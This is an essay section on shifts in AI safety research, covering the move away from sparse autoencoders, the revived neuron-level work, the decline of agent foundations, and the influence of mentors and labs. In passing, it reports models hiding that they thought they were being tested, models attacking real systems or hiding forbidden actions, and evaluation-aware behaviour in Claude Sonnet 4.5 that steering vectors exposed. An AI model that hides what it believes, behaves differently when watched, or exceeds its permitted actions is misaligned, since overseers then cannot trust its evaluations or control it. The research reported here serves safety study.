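In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a test of whether SAEs were useful in practice. They reasoned that a method that would eventually explain whole models should already help with some task. They chose the task of detecting harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts with jailbreaks, which are additions meant to get past a model's safeguards. The training set had 4,046 examples. To see how well each detector handled unfamiliar prompts, they also tested it on 3,850 examples from other sources, which included new jailbreaks.

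The rival method was a linear probe, a simple classifier that calculates w·x + b directly from the model's activity, x. It was nearly perfect on both the training examples and the unfamiliar prompts. Smith and colleagues had expected a detector built from a few SAE features to do better on the unfamiliar prompts, because it would have less room to learn accidental patterns. A detector with one SAE feature could not fit the training examples, and one with about 20 fit them but did distinctly worse than the probe on the unfamiliar prompts. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half of the gap. Linear probes also did worse when they used x̂ instead of x, which suggests that the SAEs were discarding relevant information.

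The team stopped giving priority to basic SAE research and speculated that the field had over-invested in it. It still considered SAEs useful for exploration. For example, SAEs had quickly revealed formatting differences between the harmful and harmless prompts, which a detector could have learned by mistake. Smith and colleagues wrote that their own result alone would not have changed their direction, but that other groups had found similar failures on other tasks.

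One of those groups, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could match SAEs even where SAEs had first looked promising. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) describes the more basic problem that SAEs and several other methods can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks with random weights.

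In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had given up trying to fully reverse-engineer networks and was instead working on problems with measurable results. The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and felt it had learned little in the first six months. It had been improving the trade-off between reconstruction error and the number of active features without knowing what level of error would make an SAE useful.

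Anthropic's interpretability team described a similar change a year later. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had focused mainly on breaking models down into interpretable components and describing how these interact. Over the past year it had moved toward work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and toward studying models at other levels of abstraction. Lindsey attributes this shift mainly to changes in the models. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading that reasoning may catch less misbehavior. Some had also attacked real computer systems or tried to hide forbidden actions, and Anthropic needed to find out why. The update is therefore better evidence that new problems can displace a research agenda than that negative results can.

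The wider field changed more slowly. In late 2025, Shallow Review's *Sparse Coding* estimated that the equivalent of 50 to 100 full-time researchers still worked on SAEs and related methods. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* estimated 30 to 60 for pragmatic interpretability. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) covers 138 studies, mostly from 2024 to October 2026.

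The laboratories changed direction when the method disappointed, as scientists who follow apparent success would. The wider field looks more like a case of cumulative advantage. But some of the continuing work may be useful, since Smith and colleagues had asked for more research on why SAEs fail. Projects already under way also take time to finish. Counting SAE projects by starting date would show whether people are still joining or only finishing old work.

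### New ideas or variants of old ones

The natural language autoencoder has the best claim to being a new method. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced it in May. One copy of a language model turns an activation into a written description, and a second copy uses the description to estimate the original activation. Anthropic used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but did not say so. The method is still an autoencoder trained on reconstruction error, but it uses sentences in place of a list of features, and its developers judge it partly by how well it helps auditors.

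Another recent technique, the Jacobian lens, reads out the concepts that a model represents at its intermediate layers. Anthropic introduced it in 2026, and by October it had two improved versions, according to Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) in *Circuits Updates*. Researchers normally refine a method this way once it looks promising, and early work on SAEs went much the same way. Other replacements were simpler, such as linear probes, which did so well in DeepMind's test and were a standard tool that researchers already used as a baseline.

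Some researchers have gone back to studying single neurons. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, an interpretability start-up, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that the field had misread its main evidence for superposition in image models. That evidence was a circuit Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019, in which a car detector seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, as if the network were storing the car there for later use. Cammarata now says that no later part of the network reads that combination of neurons, and knows of no other published example.

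Cammarata also retrained the image model with ordinary improvements to its design. Almost none of the neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, but at least 99 percent were in the new version. Cammarata estimates that roughly 90 percent of the units examined in Qwen3-32B, a language model, have one main function. Two projects in 2023 had found neurons much harder to interpret. In one, the typical neuron scored 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and in the other, only about 1.7 percent of neurons counted as interpretable.

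These estimates are preliminary, and Cammarata notes that they depend on what counts as one job. Applying the same procedure to a network with random settings would be a useful control, since Méloux and colleagues' criticism could apply to neurons as well as to SAEs. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) found that neurons steered a model's behavior about as well as trained methods did. Neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. testingthewaters (2026) adds in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that nobody outside the laboratories knows whether Goodfire's techniques work on models with unpublished designs.

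Attention therefore moved partly to new techniques and partly back to old ones. The aim of translating a model's internal activity into something people can read changed much less.

A citation study could easily lead to the wrong conclusion about this episode. Researchers who build on Cammarata's essay will probably also cite the early papers it criticizes, if only to explain the dispute. The essay would then score as consolidating work on the disruption index, even if it persuaded the whole field to abandon superposition. The early papers would also gain citations and could remain among the most cited.

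### Agent foundations

Agent foundations, an older agenda, lost its central place without any decisive negative result. It is theoretical work on what it means for an agent to reason, make decisions and have goals. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) set out the best-known version in 2014, before today's language models existed. In January 2024, MIRI announced that it would put policy and communications ahead of research because it no longer expected alignment research to succeed in time.

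In a comment on DeepMind's 2025 post, a researcher whom other commenters call Richard regrets the loss of the ideal behind this work. Richard complains that many in a newer generation do not even aim to solve alignment, and instead produce evaluations, forecasts and alarming demonstrations, much of which is useful mainly for persuading politicians. Richard worries that newcomers will give up on a fundamental science of intelligence before they learn that anyone tried to build one. Other commenters reply that most progress comes from modest improvements, and that methods such as monitoring a model's written reasoning could prevent a catastrophe.

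Agent foundations was early and well known but did not stay at the center of AI safety, which counts against a simple first-mover advantage. Language models gave newcomers something to experiment on, which theory could not offer. Growth may therefore have weakened one canon by bringing in people who had little use for it. If so, the shift is weak evidence about whether agent foundations was a good approach, because newcomers could have left it aside for being hard to test.

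Some conceptual work continues in small programs such as the Iliad Fellowship, during which CarolusRenniusVitellius wrote *Slouching Towards Interpretability* (2026). It argues that researchers need a clearer account of what counts as a computation inside a neural network.

### The case that growth will harden agendas

Newcomers to AI safety often learn from the same courses and mentors, a few laboratories choose much of the work, and problems with a clear measure of progress are easier to start working on than vague ones. Each of these could keep a growing field focused on the research directions its first members chose.

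One commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* blames the long dominance of mechanistic interpretability on a "genius worship culture" around Chris Olah, a pioneer of the approach. The commenter had left interpretability out of an earlier list of unsolved safety problems and considers the disappointment "entirely foreseeable." Deference to a leading figure is plausible, given the evidence from the deaths of star scientists. But it is hard to distinguish from admiration for good work, and Olah's reputation did not stop a collaborator from attacking their joint findings.

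The influence of mentors is easier to examine. According to *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, the study by Kantamneni and colleagues came out of Nanda's group in MATS, a program that pairs new researchers with experienced ones. Nanda's own team had invested heavily in SAEs, so if he had been protecting that agenda, he would have discouraged the study or softened its conclusions. In the same piece, the students write that they "really wanted SAEs to win" but that early successes kept disappearing when they looked for a strong baseline.

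One open-minded mentor does not show that mentors in general are harmless. Students who share a mentor may still move together, first toward a method and then away from it. That would make the field prone to fashions, with attention highly concentrated but shifting rapidly.

The power of a few laboratories seems to work in a similar way. DeepMind's team could decide on its own to change direction, which a field of a thousand independent researchers could not do. But the two leading teams moved toward the same kind of work, and DeepMind's post used a project by Lindsey's team as its main example. Priorities can therefore change quickly while becoming less varied. If the laboratories are wrong about what will be useful in the next few years, fewer people will be working on the alternatives.

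The argument that early agendas are hardening is strongest for problems with measurable progress. SAE researchers could always lower the reconstruction error a little further, and each improvement looked like progress. DeepMind's team admits that it did this for months. The pragmatic work that followed could have the same problem. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that interpretability researchers now have to beat simpler methods on practical tasks, so work will survive if it beats those methods, even if it adds little understanding.

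This is a real risk, but DeepMind also discovered through practical tasks that its earlier measure was misleading. Some tasks test understanding directly. In one that DeepMind recommends, researchers train a hidden goal into a model and a separate team tries to find it. That team can't easily score well without learning something true about the model.

### The case that agendas will keep changing

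AI models change so quickly that researchers soon have to show that their methods work on new ones. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the rate of misaligned behavior on its existing tests fell to zero, apparently because the model had become much better at recognizing tests. Researchers then weakened that recognition by subtracting a "steering vector", a direction in the model's internal activity, and the rate rose to about 8 percent. Google DeepMind notes that the best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which researchers had spent years developing to find cleaner directions, did no better.

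New models do not guarantee that earlier work is tested promptly, however. Laboratories released several generations of models in the roughly 17 months between Anthropic's first SAE paper and DeepMind's negative report. The idea of superposition lasted longer. If Cammarata is right, researchers relied for six years on a misread circuit from an old image model, while the technology changed almost completely. Results about what a particular model can do go out of date quickly, but a general assumption about how networks store concepts can survive from one model to the next because researchers build it into the tools they use to study each new one.

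A shared canon may also help. Researchers often call AI safety pre-paradigmatic, meaning it lacks an agreed set of problems and methods. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) brought together authors from more than a dozen organizations, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Lee Sharkey, a lead author, also co-wrote the 2022 forum post on SAEs. Having this common reference made criticism easier for Smith and colleagues, who cited its list of SAEs' flaws when they explained their change of priorities.

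Researchers can still agree on an approach too early. Another commenter on DeepMind's post quotes Thomas Kuhn's view that a paradigm earns its status by solving problems that its practitioners consider acute. By that standard, SAEs gained their status too early, because they had produced striking examples and improving scores but few cases in which they did something important better than simpler methods. The pragmatic approach should meet the same standard before courses teach it as the default.

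### Keeping room for other agendas

Funders and training programs could reserve some money for outsiders, give newcomers a wider range of mentors, or offer prizes for negative results. There is little direct evidence for any of these in AI safety, but the cases suggest where each might help.

Outsiders may need access to models as much as they need grants. Cammarata, Shone and Dunlap all studied language models that anyone can download. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues released trained natural language autoencoders for such models, so researchers without a large computing budget can test the method. Funders could pay for more of these releases and for people who did not develop the method to run early tests on the laboratories' private models.

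Success as an outsider may still depend on connections. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. But Cammarata used to work at OpenAI and co-wrote some of the field's early papers. An unknown researcher making the same argument might have waited much longer for attention. To help researchers without connections, funders could have some reviewers judge short proposals without seeing the names, then compare their choices with those of reviewers who do see them.

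Existing fellowships support some variety. MATS produced a study that undercut its mentor's agenda, the Anthropic Fellows Program supported Shone and Dunlap's return to neurons, and the Iliad Fellowship supports theory. But these examples are all published work, so they don't show which ideas applicants dropped to suit a mentor. A large program could learn more by randomly assigning some fellows to one of the mentors they would accept. If those fellows were still working on their first mentor's agenda several years later, regardless of how it had performed, mentorship would be a cause of hardening.

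Prizes for negative results may be less necessary for famous methods. The International Conference on Machine Learning accepted Kantamneni and colleagues' paper, and by 2026 Kantamneni was helping to lead the work on natural language autoencoders at Anthropic. Researchers who find that an obscure method fails have less to gain by publishing, and others can't see the results they leave unpublished. Whenever a new method becomes popular, a funder could pay for an independent comparison with simple baselines and publish the result regardless of the outcome. For SAEs, such a comparison in early 2024 might have saved the field about a year.

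DeepMind's team recommends that researchers pause after about two weeks of open-ended exploration and ask whether it is leading anywhere. The rule is meant to prevent drifting, and researchers can choose to continue. But it suits experiments better than theory, which may show no results for years. The team accepts that some of the field should pursue curiosity-driven basic science, though its members disagree about how much. Funders could protect that work by giving theorists longer grants and judging them at the end on whether their ideas led to predictions others could test.
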